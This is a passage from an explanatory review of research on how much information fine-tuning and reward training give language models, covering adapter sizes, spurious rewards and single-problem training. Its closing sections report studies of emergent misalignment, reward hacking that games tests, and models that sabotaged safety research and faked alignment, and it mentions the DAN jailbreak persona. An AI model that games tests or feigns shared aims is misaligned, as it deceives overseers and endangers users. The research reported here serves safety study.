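Format is a less likely explanation for the gains on harder tests. With 13 trained numbers, the score rose from 64.6% to 74.6% on MATH500 and from 30.0% to 54.5% on problems from the 2023 AMC, a school mathematics competition. These starting scores also came from the earlier study, so differences between the evaluations could inflate these gains too. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and needed only a change of style, perhaps towards longer answers.

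The 208 bits cover only the trained numbers. The frozen factors contain far more information, but all of it comes from pretraining, and anyone with the original model can recompute them. A random seed is enough to regenerate the matrices P. The researchers also picked the best of seven learning rates for each adapter size, which adds at most log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8 bits, and they chose the number of frozen directions after trying alternatives on smaller models. Choices like these might add a few dozen bits. The code that applies the adapter would add far more, since even one kilobyte is about 8,000 bits, but the same code would work for any task. With one kilobyte of code included, the total would still be less than a tenth of 90,000.

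### The shortest program that reaches a score

Vergara-Browne and colleagues estimated task complexity, the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score. They counted every bit of each Python script, including the data inside it, but not the standard software libraries it calls. Some programs contained a compressed prompt. Others contained a few compressed training examples and fine-tuned the model on them before answering, and the longest contained the weights of an adapter. They compressed the prompts and examples with the language model itself, so text that the model already predicts well took up very little space.

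On GSM8K, none of the three pretrained models tested scored above 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. A program of about 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and longer programs did little better. The first 545 bytes therefore added at least 42 points, while the next 150 kilobytes added about six. English-to-French translation followed a similar pattern. With 3,992 bits, the smaller Olmo3-7B improved from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches a reference.

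All these lengths are upper bounds on the information in a change, and they can be very loose because they depend on how the researchers stored it. For SmolLM3, a pretrained 3-billion-parameter model, the GSM8K score levelled off only with programs of about 5 × 10¹⁰ bits (6.2 gigabytes), roughly the size of the whole model. But Vergara-Browne and colleagues put the entire training set for this task at about 3 × 10⁷ bits. A program over a thousand times shorter could in principle produce the same weights by containing the training set and repeating the fine-tuning exactly.

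Post-training reduces the number of bits that later changes need. The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little further difference. This may be partly because post-training included training data for GSM8K.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had also been through post-training before Morris and colleagues trained their adapter, so its 208 bits measure only the change needed from that starting point. Reaching the same score from a purely pretrained model might take many more bits. In Qwen2.5-7B-Math, a version specialised in mathematics, training 196 numbers gave only 29% of the improvement from full training, compared with 87% in the Instruct version.

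### Elicitation and teaching

Task complexity gives the length of a finished program. Donoway and colleagues instead measure how much a model absorbs during supervised fine-tuning, with a quantity they call excess description length. It uses the message between Alice and Bob from the theory above, with a code based on the model's current predictions. Let ℓᵢ be the bits needed for label i just before the model trains on it, and let L be the average bits that the finished model needs for a new label of the same kind. For n labels,

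excess description length = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − nL.

Suppose five labels take 3.0, 1.5, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6 bits to encode, and the finished model takes 0.5 bits for each new label. The whole message takes 6.5 bits. Five new labels would take 2.5 bits, so the model has absorbed 4 bits that help it with new cases. Now suppose the model learns slowly, so that each of the first 500 of 1,000 labels takes 3 bits and each of the rest takes 0.5. The finished model is equally good, but it has absorbed 500 × 2.5 = 1,250 bits.

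Excess description length counts only information that transfers to new examples. If the labels are random, the finished model predicts new labels no better than before, and the excess is about zero on average, however well the model memorises the training labels. A model that memorised the 1,000 random telephone numbers would also show no excess if it were tested on other people's numbers. So excess description length can be far smaller than the novelty of a change. It can also be larger than necessary, because it depends on the training algorithm. For example, a badly chosen learning rate would add bits to the message without improving the final model.

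The two examples above correspond roughly to elicitation, which brings out an ability the model already has, and teaching, which gives it one it lacked. In experiments that Donoway and colleagues preview, the excess per token fell steadily with more data in elicitation. In teaching, it rose at first, as the model put together the parts of the skill, and fell later. A model being taught a new skill may first learn the required format very quickly, which can blur this pattern, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer tokens.

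The argument risks being circular if low excess description length is also the evidence that the ability was there beforehand. In the most convincing experiment, researchers avoided this by controlling what the models knew. They first taught models a skill such as multiplication, then measured how much information a related task required. Prior teaching cut that amount by a factor of about 10 to 100 and changed the pattern from the one seen in teaching to the one seen in elicitation. *Bits That Count* (2026) reports similar results across several model families and types of task, from arithmetic and reading comprehension to multi-step reasoning. When a model already had the ability, a few bits from a single example could often unlock a large share of its best performance.

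Other researchers have estimated this by counting trained parameters. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) found that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands. If each parameter takes 16 bits, 10 to 100 parameters hold 160 to 1,600 bits. The random choice matters because searching for the best parameters would have supplied extra information, whereas a seed is enough to specify a random set.

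Eliciting an ability takes more adapter parameters than their storage capacity would suggest. Donoway and colleagues report that in elicitation, adapters began to lag behind full fine-tuning once they had to absorb more than about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter. In teaching, the threshold was above 1 bit per parameter. At the elicitation rates, a 100-bit change would need between 1,000 and 10,000 parameters, which could memorise thousands of random bits. This is probably because a parameter must influence the right part of the network to bring out an ability, and a randomly placed one usually does so only weakly.

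*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) proposes a safety test that relies on the same contrast. The test fine-tunes a random subset of a suspect model's parameters for 100 steps on blatant examples of a behaviour, then compares the result with unrestricted fine-tuning and with similar models believed to lack the behaviour. The hypothesis is that a model that already has the behaviour will show more of it under the restriction.

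### Few bits about the right thing

Excess description length applies to supervised fine-tuning and would need further development to cover rewards. Tan and colleagues compared imitation (supervised fine-tuning) and reward training more directly, by using each to train the same adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. On three-digit addition, both methods raised the score from 77% to about 94%. They then measured how much better each adapter predicted the answers it had trained on than comparable new ones, and subtracted the gap they found for adapters trained on other sums. By this measure, imitation had stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 examples, and reward training about 57. Reward training stored some because the model already got most of the answers right, and reinforcing a correct rollout makes every token of its answer more likely.

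They also planted secrets in the training data for a second task, in which the model had to read a field from a personnel record. Some questions asked for a random code that appeared nowhere in the prompt. Imitation stored 92% of the information in two-digit codes and 60% of the information in eight-digit ones, while reward training stored none of either. The result comes close to directly confirming the limit on bits only for the eight-digit codes, where even the secrets repeated most often allowed just a few hundred guesses at a number with about 100 million possible values.

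A two-digit code contains only 6.6 bits, so guessing without repeats would find it within 100 attempts. The model made 1,536 attempts at each of the most frequent codes, but at most 10 attempts per code were right. The verdicts were enough to identify each code, but the model learned too little from so few successes with policy-gradient training. It might have stored some of these codes in the longer run or with a larger learning rate.

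The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative estimates that rewards provide 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per unit of computation than pretraining. A reasoning attempt of 10,000 tokens ends in one verdict, which carries at most one bit. That is at most 0.0001 bits per token, compared with about three in pretraining. An agent on a long task may generate a million tokens before it receives a verdict.

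Low pass rates widen the gap. Suppose the correct answer is a single token to which the model gives probability p. Seeing the answer supplies log₂(1/p) bits, while a verdict on the model's own guess supplies H(p) bits on average. At p = 0.001, the answer supplies about 10 bits and the verdict about 0.011. The verdict supplies more only when the model is right more than half the time. At p = 0.9, it averages 0.47 bits, while seeing the answer supplies 0.15.

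One reply is that the relevance of the bits matters more than their number. As the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative itself notes, much of what a model learns from the internet has little value, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment. Morris and colleagues use this idea to explain why their tiny adapters worked when trained with rewards but not with imitation. The features of a rollout that affect success correlate with the reward, so their effects add up over many rollouts, while the effects of irrelevant features tend to cancel out.

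Suppose half of a model's rollouts end by checking the answer, and checking raises the pass rate from 40% to 60%. Each pass scores +0.5 and each fail −0.5, and we compare the total score of the rollouts with a check to the total of those without. After 100 rollouts, the expected difference is 10, with a typical chance error of 5. After 10,000, the expected difference is 1,000, with an error of 50. For an irrelevant habit, such as opening with "Okay", the expected difference is zero and the errors are the same. The ratio of signal to noise grows with the square root of the number of rollouts, so the useful habit can eventually be distinguished from irrelevant ones, even though each score carries almost no information about it.

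Training by imitation does not separate useful habits from incidental ones. If the example answers all end with a check and all use semicolons, training pushes the model towards both habits equally. A large adapter can learn both, but one with 13 parameters may have to use much of its capacity for punctuation.

The same calculation shows why the starting model matters. For a habit present in a share w of rollouts, the signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to √[w(1 − w)]. If only one rollout in 1,000 includes a check, it takes about 25,000 rollouts to reach the ratio that 100 gave above. Rewards may also favour a useless habit that happens to accompany success, since the filter responds to any correlation with passing, whether or not the habit caused the pass.

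The evidence for the signal-to-noise explanation is suggestive but not conclusive. Morris and colleagues compared imitation of solutions from a dataset with reward training on the model's own solutions, so both the training method and the source of the solutions differed. They acknowledge that the results might differ if the model imitated its own outputs. In addition, *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Reasoning and Adaptation* reports that, at the largest model sizes tested, setting fewer than 0.05% of a model's weights to zero can match full fine-tuning both with rewards and with imitation.

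That second result is a weaker counterexample than it seems, because a small share of the weights can still take many bits to specify. In a model with 8 billion weights, 0.05% is 4 million, and listing which ones to delete could take up to about 50 million bits. Imitation may work well with that many bits and still fail with 208.

The complaint and the reply are compatible, since one concerns how fast bits arrive and the other how useful they are. If a change needs only a few hundred bits, a run with 90,000 verdicts can produce it even if nearly all of them are wasted. The low rate should matter more when a model has to learn many unrelated things. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suspects that reward training falls short here, producing deep skill in the areas it covers but few of the unplanned abilities that came with pretraining. Olmo3-32B needed at most 4,358 bits to reach 72.2%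 on GSM8K. If every task needed that many bits of its own, DeepSeek's 5.3 million verdicts could cover only about 1,200 tasks, even with no bits wasted.

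## Experiments on reasoning length

If a useful change needs only a few hundred bits, researchers should be able to remove most of the information from a reward and keep most of the improvement. They have tested this mainly on mathematics, where models trained on outcome rewards often write longer solutions and get more of them right.

### What changed in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The reward for DeepSeek-R1-Zero did not depend on the length of an answer, but *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model came to spend hundreds to thousands of tokens exploring and revising its solutions. Accuracy and length both jumped when the engineers raised the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. The old limit may have held length down, because an attempt that reaches the limit before giving an answer fails, however good its reasoning.

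DeepSeek describes the model as developing these strategies by itself. In one example, an intermediate version stopped partway through some algebra, wrote "wait" several times and went back to the original equation. The model's use of "wait" rose suddenly at one point in training, but a sudden rise does not show that the behaviour was new. In the worked example of two modes, mode B took over just as suddenly under a rule that never changed. DeepSeek's prompt also encouraged written reasoning from the start by describing an assistant who thinks a problem through before answering.

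Other pretrained models check their own work before any reward training. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched the test answers of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small pretrained mathematics model, for the words "rethink", "recheck" and "recalculate", and found that the model already used them before reward training. They also cite a similar observation by Liu, Chen and colleagues in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025). Reward training could therefore select for this existing habit, but these observations do not show whether it depends on the habit.

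### Habits that a model needs beforehand

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested that dependence with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They gave Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which started with similarly low scores, the same 250 steps of reward training. At about step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate, and it finished at about 60%, compared with 30% for Llama.

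The researchers used another language model to search the answers for four habits: checking a result, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Before training, Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters showed them more often than the smaller Llama, but it still rarely backtracked.

To test whether the habits caused the difference, they fine-tuned the small Llama on Countdown solutions that showed these habits, then repeated the reward training. Llama then did at least as well as Qwen. Solutions that showed the habits but reached wrong answers worked equally well, so the benefit did not come from seeing correct answers. When the solutions instead contained no reasoning, or placeholder text as long as the real reasoning, Llama stayed at roughly 30% to 35%, so extra tokens alone did not help.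 When the examples showed all four habits, reward training strengthened backtracking and checking and weakened the other two.

In a further experiment, Gandhi and colleagues collected mathematical web pages that showed the habits, had a larger Qwen model rewrite them as questions with worked reasoning, and continued Llama's pretraining on the result. After reward training, this Llama performed about as well as Qwen. A control set of the same size (8.3 million tokens), drawn from pages with little sign of the habits, led to only limited improvement.

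These results are good evidence for selection. Like the small models that never learned Clay and colleagues' film quotation, Llama produced too few examples of the right behaviour for the rewards to reinforce, and supplying examples fixed the problem. But the evidence covers only one puzzle and two small models. Llama did show the right habits occasionally, and Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' work on thresholds suggests that a run much longer than 250 steps might have reinforced them.

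### Training on a single problem

Wang and colleagues reduced the training set to one problem, copied it to fill each batch, and had the model attempt it 1,024 times per step. Their best choice was a geometry problem that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B already solved in 22% of attempts. Training on it alone raised the model's score on MATH500, a test of 500 competition problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on a set of 1,209 problems gave the same score. Training on another single problem, about wind pressure on a sail, gave 72.8%.

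The 2,000 steps produced about two million verdicts, but those verdicts contained less information. Once the problem, the code and the random seed are fixed, the answer key determines every verdict. The key to the sail problem was 12.8, and its three digits take about ten bits. Choosing that problem out of 1,209 takes about ten more, and even writing out the whole problem would take only a few hundred. The change therefore had very low novelty, although it doubled the model's score.

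The key, 12.8, was slightly wrong. The answer to the sail problem is the cube root of 2,048, which is 12.70 to two decimal places. The untrained model answered 12.7 in 58% of attempts and 12.8 in 6%. Training with 12.8 as the key led to a best score of 74.8%, and training with 12.7 led to 73.4%. A key of 4, which is wrong but which the model could learn to give, led to only 57.0%. A key of 929725, which the model never guessed, led to 64.4%.

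The reward can't have produced that last gain, because a key that no attempt matches supplies no policy gradient. Wang and colleagues traced the gain to an entropy bonus, a separate term in the training objective that favours more varied output. Twenty training steps with the bonus and no reward raised the MATH500 score from 36.0% to 63.4%. A reward for putting any answer in a box, right or wrong, raised it to 65.4%. The untrained model had boxed an answer in only 60% of its responses, and about 40% of them ended in repetition. So about four-fifths of the MATH500 gain from the sail problem could have come from getting the model to finish its answers in the expected form. Rewarding correctness added another seven points on MATH500, and an average of about six points across six mathematics tests.

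Prompting alone produced much of the same improvement. The researchers put the sail problem and a model-generated solution into the prompt of the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Its MATH500 score rose from 51.0% to 75.4% without any training, compared with 79.2% after training on that problem. Four standard examples supplied by Qwen's developers raised it to only 59.2%. Putting the sail problem in the smaller model's prompt raised its score to 59.0%, achieving about three-fifths of the gain from training. These prompting results are stronger evidence for selection than the low bit count is, because AlphaZero's rules were also short but it had to build its skill from nothing.

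Some of the improvement is harder to explain. Accuracy on the training problem approached 100% within 100 steps, but in the geometry run the average score on the six tests rose another 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. The entropy bonus kept training going by causing occasional mistakes. When one attempt in a group of eight fails, DeepSeek's scoring rule gives it −2.65, which strongly discourages whatever the model did differently. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the single problem constrains the model's exploration by penalising any variation that breaks a known solution. Late in the sail run, the model's answers to the training problem mixed the correct calculation with gibberish in several languages, while its test answers stayed readable and were 74% correct. These late gains could come from selecting rarer modes or from building something new, and the experiment does not show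 which.

The starting model mattered more than the number of problems. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 40.8% to 45.8% with the sail problem and to 43.2% with all 1,209. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that one carefully chosen mathematics problem also improved performance in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a synthetic problem combining several subjects improved it more.

Two other well-known papers from 2025, *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues) and *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues), each used supervised fine-tuning on roughly 1,000 worked solutions with long reasoning. Their training signal was far larger than the number of examples suggests. If a solution has 5,000 tokens and each token carries about one bit, as Thinking Machines Lab estimates, 1,000 solutions carry about five million bits. The solutions also demonstrate long reasoning directly, whereas an outcome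 reward can only reinforce long attempts the model has already made.

### Random and wrong rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) kept a full set of problems and removed the information from the verdicts instead. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4% on MATH500, with five different rewards.

| Reward | Which attempts scored 1 | Gain on MATH500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
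| Correct answer | Those matching the answer key | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those matching the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Wrong answer | The same, using only problems where that answer was wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Half of them, by coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Those with any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Rewarding wrong answers may help because many are close to the right one, or because a model has to produce a readable answer to match them, but neither explanation applies to random rewards. The researchers looked for an existing habit that training might be amplifying, and found one they call code reasoning. In 65% of its MATH500 answers, the untrained model wrote a Python program and then made up the program's output, because it couldn't run code. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, and the others 28.0%. Most of the rewards raised the share of code answers to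 about 90% within 15 training steps. Random rewards acted more slowly but eventually raised it to 95.6%.

If training had changed only the share of code answers, from 65% to 95.6%, and not the accuracy of each kind of answer, the overall score would have risen from 49.4% to about 59.5%, roughly half of the gain from random rewards. This estimate could be misleading if the model tends to use code on easier problems, but Shao and colleagues also tested the effect directly. When they made the untrained model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose by 15 points. Other changes, such as less repetition, may account for some of the remaining gain.

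Code reasoning also helps explain why other models gained so little. Llama models and OLMo2-7B wrote no code before training, so they had no coding habit to amplify. OLMo2-7B-SFT, a fine-tuned version, wrote code in 98% of its answers, but only 21% of those answers were right, compared with 40% of its answers without code. Making Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct start with Python cut its score from 36.8% to 8.2%. In Qwen2.5-7B, the general-purpose relative of the mathematics model, answers with code were also less accurate, and 94% of the gain from the rewards that steered its strategy came from problems on which it stopped using code.

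Unlike the uninformative rewards, which only made code more common, correct rewards raised its share at first and then lowered it as the mathematics model got better at reasoning in ordinary language. When Shao and colleagues rewarded only answers without code, the format reward stopped helping this model, while the correct-answer reward still worked. On the 2025 AIME, whose questions postdate all the models' training data, correct rewards did clearly better than the others, which changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Random rewards can evidently reproduce much of the effect of correct ones on an older test, but they are not a substitute for them.

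### How a random reward can push at all

Random scores average zero within each group, so one would expect their pushes to cancel. Shao and colleagues suggest that a safeguard in the training rule, called clipping, prevents this. Let ρ be a token's new probability divided by its probability when the model generated the rollout, and let A be the rollout's score. For each token, the rule maximises

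min[ ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ],

where clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) replaces any value of ρ outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range. With ε = 0.2, a positive score stops pushing a token up once its probability has grown by 20%, and a negative score stops pushing it down once it has fallen by 20%.

These limits affect common and rare tokens differently. A token with a probability of 1% stops receiving upward pushes at 1.2%. For a token at 90%, the upper limit would be 108%, which it can never reach, so only its downward pushes are limited, stopping at 72%. On average, random scores then favour whatever the model already tends to write. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B that includes Python, which happens to help. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three different ways, random rewards no longer gave a reliable improvement, though results varied a lot between runs and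 some still improved. They left the exact mechanism to future work in the first version of the paper, but presented clipping as the explanation in the abstract of the February 2026 revision.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment and disagree. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected no more than 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that its contribution was at most about a seventeenth the size of the ordinary update. Training without clipping often improved the model, while training with it sometimes made the model worse. Clipping did make the model's output less varied, as Shao and colleagues' account implies, but less varied output was not reliably more accurate. The runs without clipping are stronger evidence than the size comparison, because the ordinary update points in a random direction each time and largely cancels out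 over many steps, whereas a small bias adds up.

Chen and colleagues propose instead that random rewards help models that are already strong on the training problems. They support this with results from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Without clipping, random rewards raised its MATH500 score from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, before training became unstable and the score collapsed. The model also improved with clipping. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B made little progress when trained on harder problems.

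However, their theory does not explain the gains. It measures how much of the push towards correct rollouts is lost when coin tosses replace real verdicts. For a group of G rollouts with n correct, the expected loss is n(G − n)/G, which equals the entire push from real verdicts. With 12 correct rollouts out of 16, for example, both are 3, so coin tosses give no push towards correct rollouts on average. The theory can explain steadier training in strong models, since random pushes vary less when most rollouts are correct, but not an average improvement.

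A simpler possibility is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B starts so close to a better mode that many kinds of disturbance can move it there. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by Shao and colleagues' team, describes an irrelevant prompt that raised the model's MATH500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, nearly as much as random rewards did. The effect of the entropy bonus on the smaller model fits this pattern. Chance and the selection of good runs can also make the effect look larger, as they did in Mao and colleagues' experiments with coin-toss rewards. Chen and colleagues cite Oertell and colleagues (2025), who found no consistent benefit from random rewards and attributed the reported gains to quirks of the algorithms and evaluations.

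Clipping probably had little effect on DeepSeek-R1, the model that followed R1-Zero. In the first stage of R1's reinforcement learning, DeepSeek set ε to 10, so a token's probability could rise elevenfold before the upper limit applied, and the lower limit never applied.

### Contaminated test problems

Another explanation is that Qwen's pretraining data included the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) investigated this for MATH500. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, the paper found that when given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the test, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

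If so, training may have selected recall of known problems instead of better reasoning. This would still be selection, since the memorised material came from pretraining, but it would be weak evidence of how reward training affects reasoning on new problems. But memorised answers cannot be the whole explanation. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which requires at least a remembered method. When they retold the problems as different stories, the model stopped using code, so the method seems tied to familiar wording.

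Chen and colleagues cite the gains in the distilled Llama model as evidence against contamination. But they also describe both its base model and the model it learned from as contaminated on MATH500, which weakens the argument. Their finding that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained little despite possible contamination is more useful, because it suggests that having seen the test is not enough to produce large gains.

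*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for memorised answers inside the model and traces the gains to shortcuts at particular layers. It treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. That assumption is doubtful here, since a model can also start answering correctly because it has stopped repeating itself or learned to box its answer. *Checking the Checkers* considers the dispute unresolved because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing new training methods on several model families and including uninformative rewards as a control.

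### Length and ability

Longer reasoning could also be a side effect of the training formula. Liu and colleagues argue that a common version of the policy gradient has a length bias, because it divides each rollout's contribution by its number of tokens. Suppose two failed rollouts each score −0.58, one with 1,000 tokens and the other with 10,000. Each token receives a push of −0.00058 in the short rollout but only −0.000058 in the long one, so training discourages long failures less strongly than short ones. Among successes, the bias favours short rollouts. A model that often fails could therefore learn to write longer wrong answers without reasoning any better.

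This bias is a less convincing explanation for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* does not divide by length, so the bias would arise only if the company's code differed from the published formula. Even then, the bias could explain longer answers but would not by itself explain the large rise in the model's AIME score.

Length and accuracy can also change separately. In Wang and colleagues' sail run, answers to the training problem grew much longer only after about 1,300 steps, when the MATH500 score had already reached 72.2%. The remaining 560 steps added less than two points. When they trained on 1,209 problems, answers became shorter and words such as "recheck" slightly rarer, yet the model did just as well on MATH500. These runs allowed at most 3,072 tokens per answer, less than a tenth of DeepSeek's original limit, so they show that a small model can improve without writing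 more, but not whether DeepSeek's model could have reached its AIME score without long reasoning.

On Countdown, Gandhi and colleagues found that Qwen changed how it checked its work during training. Early on, it wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high", but later it tried one solution after another until it found the right one. Counting words that signal checking would miss this change. Models can also do some reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI researchers found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining. A reward that makes a model write more may therefore change how it uses its ability to reason but add little to the reasoning it can do without writing.

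## Experiments on persona and misbehaviour

Post-training can change a model's persona, the character it presents, as well as the length and accuracy of its answers. The most surprising cases are of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad conduct makes it misbehave on unrelated subjects. Selection would explain this if pretraining had linked a character's traits, because a signal that favoured one trait would then bring in the others.

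### Training on insecure code

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect and described it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security holes and didn't mention them. The resulting model praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about things unrelated to code. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives the rate of misaligned answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. The rate also varies between models. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, cite about 50% for the later GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open coding model.

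Researchers get such figures by having another language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes most gibberish.

The most informative control kept the insecure code but changed the requests, so that the user openly asked for vulnerable code for a security course. Broad misalignment then largely disappeared. The code was almost identical in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference in behaviour by itself. But its author looked like a helpful teaching assistant when the user had asked for vulnerable code, and like a saboteur or a careless programmer when the user had not.

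OpenAI researchers then produced the effect without code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 bad answers in subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Each set made the model broadly misaligned, while matching sets of good answers did not. After training on bad car advice, for example, the model suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money when asked for quick ways to make money. When the researchers mixed good and bad examples, health advice caused some misalignment once 25% of it was bad, but code did so only at 75%.

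These training sets hold far more than a few bits. At the earlier estimate of one bit per token, 6,000 insecure answers of 200 tokens each would carry about 1.2 million bits, which could be enough to specify an elaborate new character. Showing that a small signal is enough therefore requires experiments that limit either how much information training can store in the model or how much the training signal can supply.

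### Small adapters and simple rules

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned open models on bad medical, financial and sports advice. According to a summary by OpenAI's Wang and colleagues, they found emergent misalignment in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, and with a rank-1 LoRA adapter on a single weight matrix, which limits how much training can store. In a model with 14 billion parameters, up to 40% of answers were misaligned, while 99% were coherent. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports the same kind of misalignment in reward models, which score other models' answers during training and so could pass the misalignment on to them.

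A rank-1 adapter on one 4,096-by-4,096 matrix could store about 16,000 bits, assuming two bits per trained number. The medical dataset contains about 7,000 bad answers, so the adapter could store only two or three bits about each. It couldn't store the details of the advice, but it could easily store a general instruction to be harmful.

In a follow-up, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), Soligo and colleagues found that the broad solution has a lower loss on the training data than the narrow one and is more stable. We would expect this if the broad change has a shorter description, since giving harmful advice only about medicine takes both a rule and a condition on when to apply it. But the comparison does not show where the broad rule came from. It could be easy to learn because pretraining had already supplied it, or just because it is simple.

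The change is also easy to undo. OpenAI's Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training it instead on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, lowered the rate to 0.5% in the same number of steps. It looks as if the model still had its original persona and training selected it again, although the misalignment might also be quick to remove if it were a simple, newly learned habit.

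### Rewards for bad answers

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI point out that a language model instructed to be wrong wrote the bad example answers used in such experiments. A model trained to imitate thousands of them, even with a tiny adapter, might pick up the other model's whole manner, including traits that no one meant to teach. To rule this out, the team trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with rewards alone. It answered questions about coding, health, law and car maintenance, and a second language model graded the answers and rewarded the bad ones.

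The models became more misaligned as training went on, substantially so in many of the subjects. Later versions also became less coherent, so the researchers evaluated the last version with fewer than 5% incoherent answers. A reward is a single number, so it cannot convey a manner of speaking or a set of opinions, and these rewards depended only on answers in the training subject. They never favoured bank robbery, so the misbehaviour must have spread through how the model generalised. The OpenAI researchers infer that broad misalignment is "easy to specify" and may draw on something the model already represents.

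The models' written reasoning supports this. Before this training, o3-mini often wrote that it was ChatGPT. Models rewarded for bad advice referred to other characters much more often, including a "bad boy persona" and DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a character that users invented to get chatbots to break their rules. The model could not have learned about DAN from a reward, so it must have learned about the character earlier.

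The model's starting behaviour also made a difference, as selection would predict. When the researchers repeated the runs on a version of o3-mini trained without safety data, it became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary version. In the experiments with example answers, by contrast, GPT-4o models with and without safety training had responded about equally. This difference makes sense because a reward, unlike an example, can only reinforce what the model already does.

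### Rewards for cheating

Many developers reward cheating by accident. In reward hacking, a model earns its reward without doing the task, for instance by making a program's tests pass when the program does not work. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on coding tasks from the company's production training in which cheating was possible (*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, November 2025). According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share the aims of their training.

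When the training prompt described cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but the broader misalignment largely disappeared. Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting. It resembles the control with the security course, since in both cases the bad act no longer suggests a bad character.

Jose and Stastny reproduced both findings with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and a very small training signal. They gave 103 coding problems incorrect tests, so a model generally had to cheat to pass. The prompt hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before any test ran. Training lasted 24 steps of four problems each. Even if the model had made 100 attempts at every problem, the verdicts would have carried fewer than 10,000 bits. The models that learned to cheat ended up cheating nearly 100% of the time. At that point every attempt in a group earned the same reward and learning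 stopped, so most of the useful signal came from the short period when cheating took over.

The resulting misalignment was small. The researchers averaged ten measures of misbehaviour, one of which comes from a blackmail scenario that critics consider unrealistic. The average without that measure rose from 0.265 to 0.298 when models learned to cheat. Models given inoculation prompts scored about the same as those that never learned to cheat.

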